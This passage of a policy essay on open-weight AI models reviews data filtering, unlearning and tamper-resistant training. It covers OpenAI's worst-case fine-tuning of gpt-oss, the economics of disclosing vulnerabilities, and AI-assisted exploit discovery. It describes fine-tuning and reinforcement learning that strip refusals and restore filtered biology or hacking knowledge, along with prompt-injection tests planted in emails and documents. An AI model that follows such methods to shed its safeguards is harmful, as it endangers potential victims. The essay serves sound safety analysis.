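The second half of the ageing argument is doubtful, because the newer model doesn't have to be hosted. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, and the altered models that Stokel-Walker found in November included versions of two recent models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1. If a criminal moves from an old uncontrolled model to a new uncontrolled one, the old model is obsolete but nobody is safer. The argument is therefore a sound defence of a particular past release, but not of a policy of continuing to release models.

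An old model becomes somewhat less dangerous where people keep improving their defences. For example, a model that can exploit the browser flaws known in September 2026 but cannot find new ones will lose nearly all of its targets within a few months, because browsers mostly update themselves. Spam filters can likewise learn to catch the kinds of messages an older model writes. But this depends on the defender as much as on the model. A server still running the 2021 version of Log4j will be as vulnerable to an old model in 2030 as it was when the model came out, and judging by the patching figures, there will probably be plenty of neglected machines.

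Becoming outdated does much less to limit a model's harm when the model is already good enough to misuse. Stable Diffusion 1.5 makes worse pictures than its successors, but it stayed in use after it was withdrawn, partly because it is small enough to run on a home computer and people have built many additions for it. Someone who wants to humiliate a classmate with a fake picture doesn't need the latest image generator.

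Help with a pathogen is the worst case, because a software update can't protect people from a virus. Somebody has to develop a vaccine, and people have to take it. A model's help with a dangerous step may also become more useful as laboratory equipment gets cheaper. As computers get cheaper, a small group may eventually be able to afford to run a model that only a well-funded group can run today. An old set of weights can therefore become more dangerous with age, while the developer who published it gains no control over it.

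## Whether a capability can be removed from the weights

A developer who could reach every copy of a model would still need a fix to send. Nobody can edit out a model's knowledge of viruses the way the Log4j volunteers edited their code, so developers have to change the training. Researchers have tried making such changes before, during and after a model acquires its knowledge.

### Filtering, unlearning and tamper resistance

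A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, where it learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. Data filtering removes documents about a dangerous subject from that collection before pretraining, so the model never learns from them.

In unlearning, the developer fine-tunes a finished model on some text it should forget and some it should keep. One common method, RMU, pushes the model's internal activity towards a random pattern when it processes text about the unwanted subject, and keeps the activity much the same for everything else. The model then does badly on questions about that subject, but the knowledge can often be recovered. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes the same weakness in ordinary safety training.

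Tamper-resistant training tries to make the knowledge harder to recover. In one version, the developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning, adjusts the weights to make the attack less effective, and repeats this many times. The inventors of such defences often report that they withstand thousands of examples. But Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers attack them, even the best defences last only several hundred steps (individual adjustments of the weights). Those that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

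### A model that never read the documents

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of filtering. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. To build the filter, they had another language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons. The stricter version discarded any training document containing at least two of these terms, which removed more than 8 per cent of the documents, many of them harmless. A gentler version used a small classifier to keep some of the harmless ones in the last part of training. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model.

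The researchers tested the models on facts that are related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent on the standard multiple-choice test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone and added a harder format in which the model could not compare the answers. The filtered models did no better than chance in the harder format, and their general knowledge did not suffer.

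The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times what the rival methods withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a method related to unlearning, but did not restore any of the filtered knowledge.

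One such attack costs about $50 in computing, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 training steps can probably run thousands. They think the harder part is getting the text, since the research dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would be harder to assemble. That may stop most people from doing it themselves, but once one person succeeds and posts the altered model, anyone can download it for free.

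The filtered models still did well when the researchers gave them a scientific abstract containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

This finding is less damaging than it may sound, because the test mostly measured reading comprehension. The researchers had asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract, and someone who has the right paper can read it without a model. It matters more whether a model with no background in virology could find the right papers and use them in a long, complicated project. Human experts search better than novices, and the same may be true of models, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test on large models.

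### Why filtering did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, with a less encouraging result. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company reused a filter from an earlier model and cut several biology datasets by about half. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. After they trained both models to stop refusing, the two scored about the same on biology, and the researchers concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

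This is weaker evidence against filtering than it looks. A model that reads half the papers on a subject can still learn most of the facts, because important facts appear in many papers. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly everything on their subject, even if that meant losing a lot of harmless text. They also compared filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model, whereas gpt-oss and o4-mini may differ in many other ways. Casper and colleagues suspect that success depends on the details of the filtering, which are hard to compare because developers often don't publish how much they removed. Without test results, a developer's assurance that it filtered the data is therefore weak evidence that the filtering worked.

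### Stronger filters and cheap attacks

Two studies from 2026 tried to improve on removing whole documents. Both used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and checked whether the models remained good at biology, the most closely related subject.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data, since an otherwise harmless article may contain one dangerous passage. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to using about 1/30 of the compute. The model's medical answers were often fluent nonsense; one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria and then repeated the word "bacteria" over and over.

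Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used some of the removed documents in training. Ordinary training adjusts the weights in steps, each making the next token in a text more likely. After every 50 of these steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on medical documents, making the text less likely. They then measured how much medical text an attacker would need to fine-tune the model on before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. The results below are for their largest model, which has about a billion parameters.

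| Method | Medical text needed (millions of tokens) | Compared with filtering documents |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 | 1 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Filtering words and phrases | 0.23 | 2.2 |
| Filtering documents and suppressing medicine during pretraining | 2.09 | 20 |

A twentyfold improvement is large, and the advantage over filtering alone grew with model size. But 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01 per cent of the model's pretraining tokens, and every method in the table failed during the attacks that Glarou and Jaggi ran. These figures also cannot be compared with the 300 million tokens reported by O'Brien and colleagues, who used a larger model and tested it on questions.

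Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, studied a case closer to a real danger. Protein language models learn patterns in the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins, much as chatbots learn patterns in words. Biologists use them to predict the effects of mutations, among other things, which could also help someone design a more dangerous virus. Developers commonly leave viral data out of training as a safeguard. The researchers did the same with models of up to 3 billion parameters. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but left them about as good on others, and the effect was greater in larger models. But fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance, at a cost of no more than about $80 even for the largest model. An attacker wouldn't need to assemble secret material in this case, because the sequences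 come from a public database.

All these models are small. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. So far, filtering has weakened larger models more, relative to unfiltered models of the same size. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse if very large models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses.

### OpenAI's search for the worst case

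Developers can't count on removing a capability, so they need to know how much of it an attacker could bring out. OpenAI ran fine-tuning tests on gpt-oss-120b to find this out before releasing the model. For these tests, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with machine learning expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

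The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests brought its refusals close to zero without making it less capable. For biology, they trained it to search the web and gave it specialist datasets. For cybersecurity, they gave it 264 "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a program or decodes a file to find a hidden piece of text. They also let it browse the web during these challenges, but blocked pages that contained solutions.

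The researchers mainly compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "high" risk level. In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It generally outperformed three downloadable Chinese models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but mostly by small margins. The comparison probably exaggerates its lead, because the researchers did not fine-tune the Chinese models in the same way. In cybersecurity, the extra training made almost no difference. The model stayed below o3 and could not complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

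According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model had not reached the "high" level. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel object that OpenAI was applying its own rules without outside oversight, and that comparing a model with what already exists makes the standard "a moving target". Outside reviewers such as METR influenced the method, but OpenAI alone made the decision. Still, Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer has reported fine-tuning it as an attacker would before release.

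The tests can't measure what people will be able to do with gpt-oss later, because the software around its weights will improve even though the weights stay the same. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple tools and note that other researchers have had more success with software that divides a job among several copies of a model. They also had no real examples of previously unknown software flaws to train on. They suggest that training the model on the documents that were filtered out might teach it more than reinforcement learning did.

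An attacker can also try more often. The researchers estimated that the model would solve 75 per cent of the professional-level challenges if given 367 attempts at each. That many failures would probably expose someone attacking a live network, but would not matter to someone searching a copy of open-source code for flaws at home.

The comparison with o3 also soon became outdated. In August 2025 the researchers thought the best models were still well below the level of expert hackers. By April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute had found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when told to. A developer releasing a stronger model therefore can't rely on OpenAI's reassuring result, although gpt-oss itself is no more dangerous than before.

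### Why hacking is harder to remove than virology

Many of gpt-oss's failures in the hacking exercises had little to do with security. The model misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools, ignored hints and gave up on promising approaches. A developer who wants a better programming assistant will try to correct these weaknesses, which will probably also make the model better at hacking.

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, and that its hacking skill came from training in coding, reasoning and working independently. The blogger beren (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, suspects that Anthropic explicitly trained it for such tasks. If beren is right, developers have more control over hacking skill than Anthropic's account implies, because they could leave that training out.

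Filtering looks more promising for biology than for hacking. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it works for precise facts found in a small share of the training documents. Knowledge of how to make a particular virus spread more easily fits that description, and few chatbot users would miss it. Knowledge of how programs fail, however, appears throughout textbooks, bug reports and patch descriptions, and programmers need it to write safe code. Filtering strictly enough to remove it all would probably leave a poor programming assistant, while a looser filter may not remove much hacking skill, as Kimi K3.1 Pro's high score despite Moonshot's filtering suggests.

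Some signs suggest that developers can separate hacking skill from coding skill a little. ITPro reports that when Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, it tried to "differentially reduce" the model's hacking ability. According to The Decoder, the model was much better at coding than its predecessor, while *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the blogger thezvi, describes its hacking ability as similar. The training may have held that ability back, but Anthropic keeps the weights private, so outsiders can't check whether a little fine-tuning would release it. Anthropic also added a system to block dangerous requests.

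*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports an unlearning method that greatly lowered a model's scores on quiz questions about cyberattacks while hardly affecting its general knowledge of computing. But a model that does badly on such questions may still be able to work out an exploit by reading the code and trying things.

### Testing while the developer can still act

If developers could patch a capability, it would matter less how early testers found it. But *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that a developer who learns that a filter has failed may have to retrain the model from scratch, which only organisations with a great deal of money and expertise can do. If the weights are already public, the correction can help only people who use the next model.

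The developer can still hold the model back before release, as OpenAI did in July 2025 when it postponed gpt-oss to do more safety testing. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards before release, because they can do little monitoring afterwards.

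Casper and colleagues note that a developer testing a model before release may discover only at the end of a long training run that its filter worked poorly. By then, the developer has spent the money and has a strong reason to release the model anyway. Trying the filter on small models first would help, since Rathi and Radford found that the effects of filtering changed fairly predictably with model size. But a small model may be too weak to show a dangerous skill, which is why researchers keep using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous skills.

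Testers also need permission to alter the model. The public gpt-oss contest did not allow this, and it began only after the weights were released. Casper and colleagues discuss an alternative in which outsiders fine-tune the model on the developer's servers before release. The developer can then monitor what they try, including any misuse.

Scrutiny after release still helps improve the methods. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code so that others could study them, and outside researchers showed that many tamper-resistant defences were weaker than their inventors had thought. *TamperBench* (2026) makes such checks easier by providing a common set of tests, and reports the results of nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models. This is close to what Raymond had in mind, except that the improvements reach only future models.

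## Whether publishing a finding helps defenders or attackers more

Someone who discovers that a downloadable model can build exploits usually can't remove that ability from the weights, and certainly can't change the copies people already have. They still have to decide whether to tell the public. Coordinated disclosure doesn't settle that decision, because it assumes a fix will be ready when the news comes out.

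### A simple model of publication

A simple calculation illustrates when publishing lowers harm. Let 1 be the harm attackers would do if they had the finding and nobody responded. Let *q* be the chance that they get it even if the discoverer stays silent. The expected harm from silence is then *q*. Let *a* be the share of the harm that a fix removes. If the discoverer publishes with the fix ready, attackers certainly have the finding, but the harm they can do falls to 1 − *a*. Publishing therefore lowers harm only if *a* is greater than 1 − *q*, the chance that attackers would not have got the finding if the discoverer had stayed silent.

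| Finding | *q* | *a* | Harm after silence | Harm after publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw with a good patch | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Capability that attackers probably won't discover | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Capability that attackers almost certainly will discover | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Publishing the software flaw cuts the expected harm by a third. Publishing the first capability makes the expected harm nearly seven times as large, while publishing the second raises it by only about 5 per cent. When *a* is zero, publication at best leaves the expected harm unchanged.

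Even for the software flaw, the choice between publishing and staying silent is closer than it looks. With *q* at 0.15, publishing is better only if the fix removes more than 85 per cent of the harm. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI and vulnerability research, cites a finding that a patch for programs on office computers can take more than six months to reach 90 per cent of the machines. It also cites a study of 4,080 security fixes, about 7 per cent of which did not fully remove the flaw. If 90 per cent of owners install patches and 93 per cent of patches work, *a* averages about 0.84, which makes silence very slightly better. The model also makes publication look better than it is, because it ignores the time that repair takes, when many machines are still exposed.

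### Rescorla's doubt

In 2005 Rescorla used much the same reasoning to ask whether looking for software flaws is worthwhile. If an honest researcher finds a flaw first, the news and the patch come out together, and attacks on unpatched machines then do C_pub of harm to society. If attackers find it first, they exploit it privately, doing C_priv of harm, until somebody notices. The patch then comes out, and the public attacks follow anyway. Disclosure is worthwhile only if *p*(C_priv + C_pub) is greater than C_pub, where *p* is the chance that attackers rediscover the flaw. This is the earlier condition, with *p* in place of *q* and C_priv/(C_priv + C_pub) in place of *a*.

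Written this way, *a* may be far below 0.9. Rescorla expected private exploitation to be small, because few attackers would know about the flaw and wide use of it would attract attention. Some observers put the average time before a leak at about a month. Owners are slow to patch, so most attacks come after disclosure, whoever found the flaw. If private exploitation does a tenth as much damage as public exploitation, *a* is only 0.09, and disclosure is worthwhile only when the chance of rediscovery exceeds 91 per cent.

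Rescorla also thought rediscovery might be very rare. If a program has almost unlimited flaws and people find them in random order, two people will hardly ever find the same one. Even if attackers would eventually find every flaw, keeping quiet postpones the harm. Most people would rather suffer a loss later than now, so economists discount future losses. Rescorla calculated that, at a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, disclosure is worthwhile only if a discovery by attackers does at least 12 per cent more harm than one by an honest researcher. At 12 per cent a year, it has to do at least 52 per cent more. Rescorla suggested moving some of the effort from finding flaws to recovering from attacks.

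Two of these assumptions now look too pessimistic. OpenBSD's old flaws did become scarcer, so the supply is not unlimited everywhere. Attackers can also exploit a flaw privately for much longer than a month. Lbath and colleagues cite an average of 312 days between the first attack on an unknown flaw and its disclosure. In such cases, an early patch can prevent much harm. But Rescorla was right that the answer depends on how often different people find the same flaw, which hardly anyone had measured.

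### How often two people find the same flaw

In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris collected 2,679 vulnerabilities, nearly all of them serious, in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone operating system Android, and OpenSSL. They found that 340 of these, or 12.7 per cent, had been rediscovered, meaning that two different parties reported the same flaw before the patch became public. In Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. An earlier version of the study gave higher rates for the two browsers, partly because it counted duplicates generated by Google's testing software.

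The method misses some rediscoveries. Two groups found Heartbleed within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only one. People have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out, and attackers don't report flaws at all. The method also counts some false rediscoveries, because some people submit the same flaw under several names to collect more than one reward.

Ablon and Bogart (2017) got much lower figures in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, their study for the research organisation RAND. They had rare access to a private collection of more than 200 exploits, gathered between 2002 and 2016, for flaws that had no patch when they were found. Outsiders found and disclosed 5.76 per cent of these flaws in a typical year, 0.87 per cent over 90 days, and 40 per cent over the full 14 years.

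Herr and colleagues think most of the gap comes from the two studies asking different questions. They counted flaws that any two parties had both reported to the maker. Ablon and Bogart counted flaws that one secretive group and the public had both found. People who build exploits for spies choose flaws that get them into a particular kind of system, whereas people who report flaws to makers report a much wider range. The two groups may also search differently. Automated testing, which feeds a program junk until it crashes, often finds different flaws than reading the code does. The RAND collection was also small, with reliable dates for only about 127 flaws.

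Neither study measures *q* itself, because honest researchers who report duplicates are not attackers, and RAND could not see rediscoveries by other groups that also kept quiet. Still, the rates show how good a fix would have to be if *q* were about the same size.

| Flaws studied | Share that someone else found | Harm a fix must remove for publication to help |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's collection, 90 days | 0.87% | More than 99.1% |
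| RAND's collection, one year | 5.76% | More than 94.2% |
| Chrome | 10.8% | More than 89.2% |
| Firefox | 14.0% | More than 86.0% |
| Android | 21.9% | More than 78.1% |
| RAND's collection, 14 years | 40% | More than 60% |

Based on these figures, keeping a flaw secret for three months while the maker writes a patch is fairly safe, but keeping it secret permanently is not. The figures therefore support coordinated disclosure more than immediate publication or permanent secrecy.

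Ablon and Bogart offer two explanations for low overlap. A program may have so many flaws that people seldom find the same one, or the flaws may be very hard to find. If there are many, patching one protects users only a little, because an attacker can use another.

### What AI has done to these rates

AI has made software flaws much easier to find, and some programs have many of them. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scanned about 6,000 files of Firefox code in two weeks in early 2026. The model produced 112 separate reports, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, confirmed 22 of them as vulnerabilities. Experts had been examining that code for decades. HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for people who report flaws, argues that the industry assumed flaws were scarce only because its tools found them slowly.

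People who use similar AI models don't search for flaws at random, which weakens Rescorla's reasoning that a large supply of flaws should make rediscovery rare. Jacob Bachmeyer argued on an open-source security mailing list in April 2026 that a model will give similar results to anyone who asks a similar question, so maintainers should treat the flaws it finds as already public. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat, replied that independent groups using AI were reporting the same flaws during the embargo period. Bagnall (2026) reported in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that people had submitted "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, more than once.

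If *q* is about a third, a fix has to remove only 67 per cent of the harm for publication to help. But that estimate rests on the impressions of a few maintainers, not a study. Another contributor, signing as "ROI AI" in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), disagreed, saying they had reported about a dozen flaws to one major project and nobody had called them duplicates. The contributor added that duplicates, where they occur, help maintainers decide what to repair first. Herr and colleagues gave similar advice in 2017, because a flaw that two honest people have found is more likely to be found by an attacker too.

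Rising rediscovery is a reason to publish sooner, but AI also makes publication more dangerous. Bagnall points out that AI models make it easier to turn a patch or an announcement into an exploit, so it matters more than before that everyone patches at the same time. In the model's terms, *q* goes up while *a* goes down, and the net effect could go either way. Bagnall suspects the answer depends on the software. The maker of a self-updating browser can release a patch at once, while some organisations employ people full-time to plan upgrades of their cloud systems.

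The public records for 2026 don't yet show a disaster. Lbath and colleagues found that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities had more than doubled, and that people were reporting severe flaws at least ten years old several times more often. They found no noticeable change in the time from report to fix or from disclosure to attack. Joos (2026) reports in *AI finds plenty of security flaws* that the security company VulnCheck traced 1,061 vulnerabilities from the first half of the year to AI-assisted discovery and confirmed attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent. CyberScoop reports that this is in line with the rate for vulnerabilities in general.

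Attackers ignore most flaws, so those figures are reassuring about the average flaw but less so about the few that attackers want. Joos also reports that the median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack fell from 120 days to 80, which fits poorly with the finding of no noticeable change. The two studies used different records, and half a year may be too short to show a trend. It does seem clear that attackers have access to the new methods. Lbath and colleagues found that by October 2025 AI agents could find flaws in real software, prove them real and patch them without human help, and that open-weight models could do the first two within months.

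### The Goldilocks zone

So far *q* has been a single number, but it varies between attackers. A government's hackers may already have a finding that a teenager could never make. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the finding but not to discover it themselves.

The number of people who could use a finding but could not have discovered it depends on what someone publishes. Only a few of the world's best scientists could make certain discoveries, so publishing one of those helps nearly everyone capable of applying it. Publishing ready-made exploit code also helps people with almost no skill, such as "script kiddies", amateurs who run attack programs that other people wrote.

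Suppose there are 1,000 attackers who would each do the same amount of harm. Fifty could discover a method themselves, 250 (including those 50) could follow a written description, and all 1,000 could run a finished tool. Publishing the description raises the number of capable attackers from 50 to 250, so the effective *q* is 0.2 and a fix has to remove more than 80 per cent of the harm. Publishing a tool for the same method raises the number to 1,000, so *q* is 0.05 and the fix has to remove more than 95 per cent.

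Publication can therefore do harm even if the best attackers already know the finding. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable wrongdoers. However, the top 50 attackers may account for most of the harm, in which case the effective *q* is higher than a head count would give.

Who benefits also depends on which part of an AI system is published. A scientific paper is most useful to skilled groups that could not quite have come up with the idea themselves. Code helps people who understand the paper but can't turn it into a program. Weights help people who can't afford to train a model, which for the largest models is almost everyone. AI also changes who benefits from a published report. A model that explains the report and writes the code lets less skilled people use it, while others who once needed the report can get the same result by asking a model.

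### Examination that adds to what a model can do

When researchers report a software flaw and owners patch it, the program has one fewer flaw, which is why scrutiny made OpenBSD safer. Elicitation is the search for ways to bring out what a model can do. By contrast with a patch, publishing a better prompt, tool or fine-tuning method doesn't change the model's weights, but it lets everyone with a copy do more with the model.

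Even a trivial change to a prompt can affect a model's test scores. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. For the mathematics tests, the evaluators used a prompt from Z.ai with instructions to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. The model's scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without this prompt. The instructions contained no mathematics, so the model could already solve the additional problems it got right with them, or at least present its answers in a form that the test accepted.

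The wording of a request also affected whether GLM-5.2 refused it. The model refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests but none of the ten tasks that involved building exploits step by step. CAISI describes its misuse results as a lower bound because it used only prompts, while someone with a downloaded copy can remove the refusals altogether.

Raymond's argument about eyeballs also applies to dangerous AI capabilities, but the result is less reassuring. Suppose each person who experiments with a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a much better way to bring out a dangerous skill. A team of 20 evaluators then has about a 2 per cent chance of finding it before release, while a thousand users have a 63 per cent chance of finding it afterwards. This would be good news for a software bug, because someone could then fix it.

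*Thoughts on open source AI*, an essay its author only about half endorses, raises the same worry and adds that evaluators may have no better tools than the public. The author also worries that a model could become dangerous a few months after release, when people can combine it with a more capable hosted model.

The contrast with software is only partial. Studying programs has also taught people new kinds of attack, which they can use on other programs. Elicitation has limits, because a prompt can't bring out knowledge the model never acquired, and OpenAI's extra training barely improved gpt-oss's hacking skill. Honest users also benefit from better prompts. But in software, patches help offset the harm from new attacks, and open-weight models have nothing equivalent.

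### What defenders gain from a capability report

Defenders can respond to a report of a dangerous capability without changing the model, for example by patching their own systems faster. The share of harm this prevents counts towards *a*. If *a* were always zero, nobody should ever publish such a report. Even a weak response is enough to justify publication when attackers will almost certainly find out anyway. If the probability of that, *q*, is 0.95 and the warning prevents 10 per cent of the harm, the expected harm is 0.90 with publication, compared with 0.95 without it.

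CAISI judged GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, to be about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model that Anthropic had released four months earlier. A hospital's security team could reasonably take this as a warning that anyone may before long be able to do on a private computer what the best hosted models can do now. Attackers learned less from the assessment because they could already download the model and try it.

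A detailed report also helps defenders decide what to do first. ExploitBench, which evaluators also gave Kimi K3, tests whether a model can build exploits for 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. It supplies the patch for each flaw. GLM-5.2 reached 21.4 per cent of the possible goals, and Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview reached 57.2 per cent. Since the test starts from a published patch, these results are a reason to install browser updates quickly. CAISI also tried to hijack the model with hostile instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of the publicly available attacks worked, which is useful for a company to know when choosing a model to read its mail.

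Reports can also improve decisions about what to release. *Thoughts on open source AI* proposes that a developer test a model as its users might, tell the people at risk what it can do, and release the weights only once those people are protected. Software researchers often give the maker a deadline, but under this proposal the developer would have to wait however long protection took. A reader objected that nobody except the developer would then have much incentive to finish the protections, so the rule could become a ban in practice. The author accepts part of this objection and suggests fining companies that delay. Even without such a rule, a report on one model can influence the decision about whether to release the next.

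None of these benefits requires publishing instructions for an attack. CAISI published scores and general descriptions, not working exploits. Google had earlier taken a similar approach in cryptography. It proved that it could break SHA-1, an old method of checking that nobody has altered a file, but at first withheld the details that others would have needed to repeat the attack. A careful report can warn defenders without giving instructions to the 250 moderately skilled attackers in the earlier example.

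If a developer publishes a finding without the method, outsiders can't reproduce the finding to check it, and the developer could exaggerate a danger to advertise its model or discourage competitors. Developers could reduce this problem by giving the full method to a few independent testers, as CERT/CC gives the details of a flaw to the maker of the affected software.

### Public attack tools

A model that builds exploits is more like an attack tool than a bug, although most comparisons between models and software concern bugs. The security researcher H. D. Moore started the best-known free attack tool, Metasploit, in 2003. It collects working exploits in a common format, so a user can choose a target and run an attack without writing any code. Cobalt Strike, a commercial product released in 2012, imitates an intruder who has already broken into a network. Companies hire testers to use both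 tools against their own systems.

Security specialists have long argued about whether attack tools should be easy to get. Supporters say a company can't know whether its defences work until somebody attacks them, and that a successful break-in persuades managers to pay for patches when a written warning does not. They add that serious criminals have their own tools. Critics reply that a public tool also helps criminals who could never have written one, and saves the others time and money.

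Some evidence supports the critics. Rescorla cites research by Browne and colleagues, which found relatively few intrusions when attackers had only a description of a flaw, and a dramatic increase once tools to exploit it became available. This pattern fits the Goldilocks zone. But the research is older than Metasploit, and the tools may not have caused the whole increase, because people are more likely to write tools for flaws that already interest attackers. The research also did not measure how many break-ins companies prevented by testing their own systems.

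Public exploit tools probably help amateurs more than experts. In a RAND study by Ablon and Bogart, a group of experts took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit. A public tool would have saved them about three weeks, while an amateur might never have managed to write the exploit without one.

Cobalt Strike's seller vets buyers, but criminals obtained pirated copies, and ransomware gangs came to rely on them. In 2023 Microsoft and Fortra, which now owns the product, obtained a US court order to disrupt servers running these copies. The next year, police in several countries had 593 internet addresses linked to the pirated copies taken offline. Fortra said in 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies it could see had fallen by 80 per cent in two years. That is the company's own count, and some attackers had switched to other tools, but the campaign probably made attacks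 harder.

Vetting did not keep Cobalt Strike away from criminals, which weakens the case for relying on restricted access to models. But because the product was restricted, the company behind it could tell legitimate copies from stolen ones and help the police. The police could also shut down the internet servers through which Cobalt Strike controls infected computers. Someone who writes exploits with a downloaded model needs no such server, because the model can run on a private machine with no internet connection.

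Each exploit in Metasploit works against particular flaws and becomes less useful as system owners patch them, so the collection's maintainers have to keep adding new exploits. A model that can turn patches into exploits can produce new ones itself, and the model's owner doesn't have to wait for anyone to publish them.

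## Whether defences outside the model can serve as the fix

An attacker whose model builds exploits still needs a vulnerable target. If a hospital has already patched its server, even a flawless exploit for the old vulnerability will fail. The patch is a downstream defence, meaning one outside the model. Such defences are the best answer to the claim that a dangerous capability has no patch, because the people who want a repair can make it themselves. In the earlier example, none of the 100 malicious holders would install a safer model, but they do not decide whether the hospital updates its server.

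Downstream defences also protect a patched server from an exploit whether the exploit came from a downloaded model, a stolen one, a hosted one whose safeguards failed, or a skilled person. Even a government that banned open-weight models would want these defences. The dispute is about whether they can be ready in time, and prevent enough of the harm, to justify releasing a model that nobody can recall.

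### What a release adds to the danger

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) makes defence part of the test for a release. In its six-step framework for marginal risk, an assessor specifies the threat, then looks at how much of that harm already happens without open models and what already protects people from it. The assessor then weighs the evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily defenders could deal with the addition, and finally states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier studies disagreed partly because they had examined different steps, and that the research of the time was too limited to show how much risk open models added.

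The defence step matters because better defences can offset the harm from a new model, as a hypothetical case of email fraud shows. Suppose criminals send a million fraudulent emails a day and filters stop 99 per cent, so 10,000 get through. A newly released model lets the criminals send twice as many, and better wording cuts the filters' success rate to 98.5 per cent. Now 30,000 get through, three times as many as before. If the filter makers then raise the success rate to 99.5 per cent, the number falls back to 10,000, and the only lasting effect of the release is more work for the filter makers.

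An assessment like this can go out of date quickly. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in government tests in July 2026, Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution, the most severe outcome, on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models averaged 20. An assessor could reasonably have concluded that downloadable models added little to the danger from finished exploits, but within weeks a Chinese company announced a downloadable model that could build them.

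Another criterion in the framework is how easily people *could* defend themselves, which is different from whether they will have done so by release day. Most owners of old Log4j servers could have patched them in an afternoon, but many still have not.

### Strengthen first, release afterwards

In his 2023 essay *Thoughts on open source AI*, Sam Marks tries to close that gap with a rule that a release must wait until the people at risk are protected. He leaves open whether the developer, a government or a third party should do the testing and certify that the world is ready. The testers should be able to fine-tune the model and combine it with the best hosted model, as users will.

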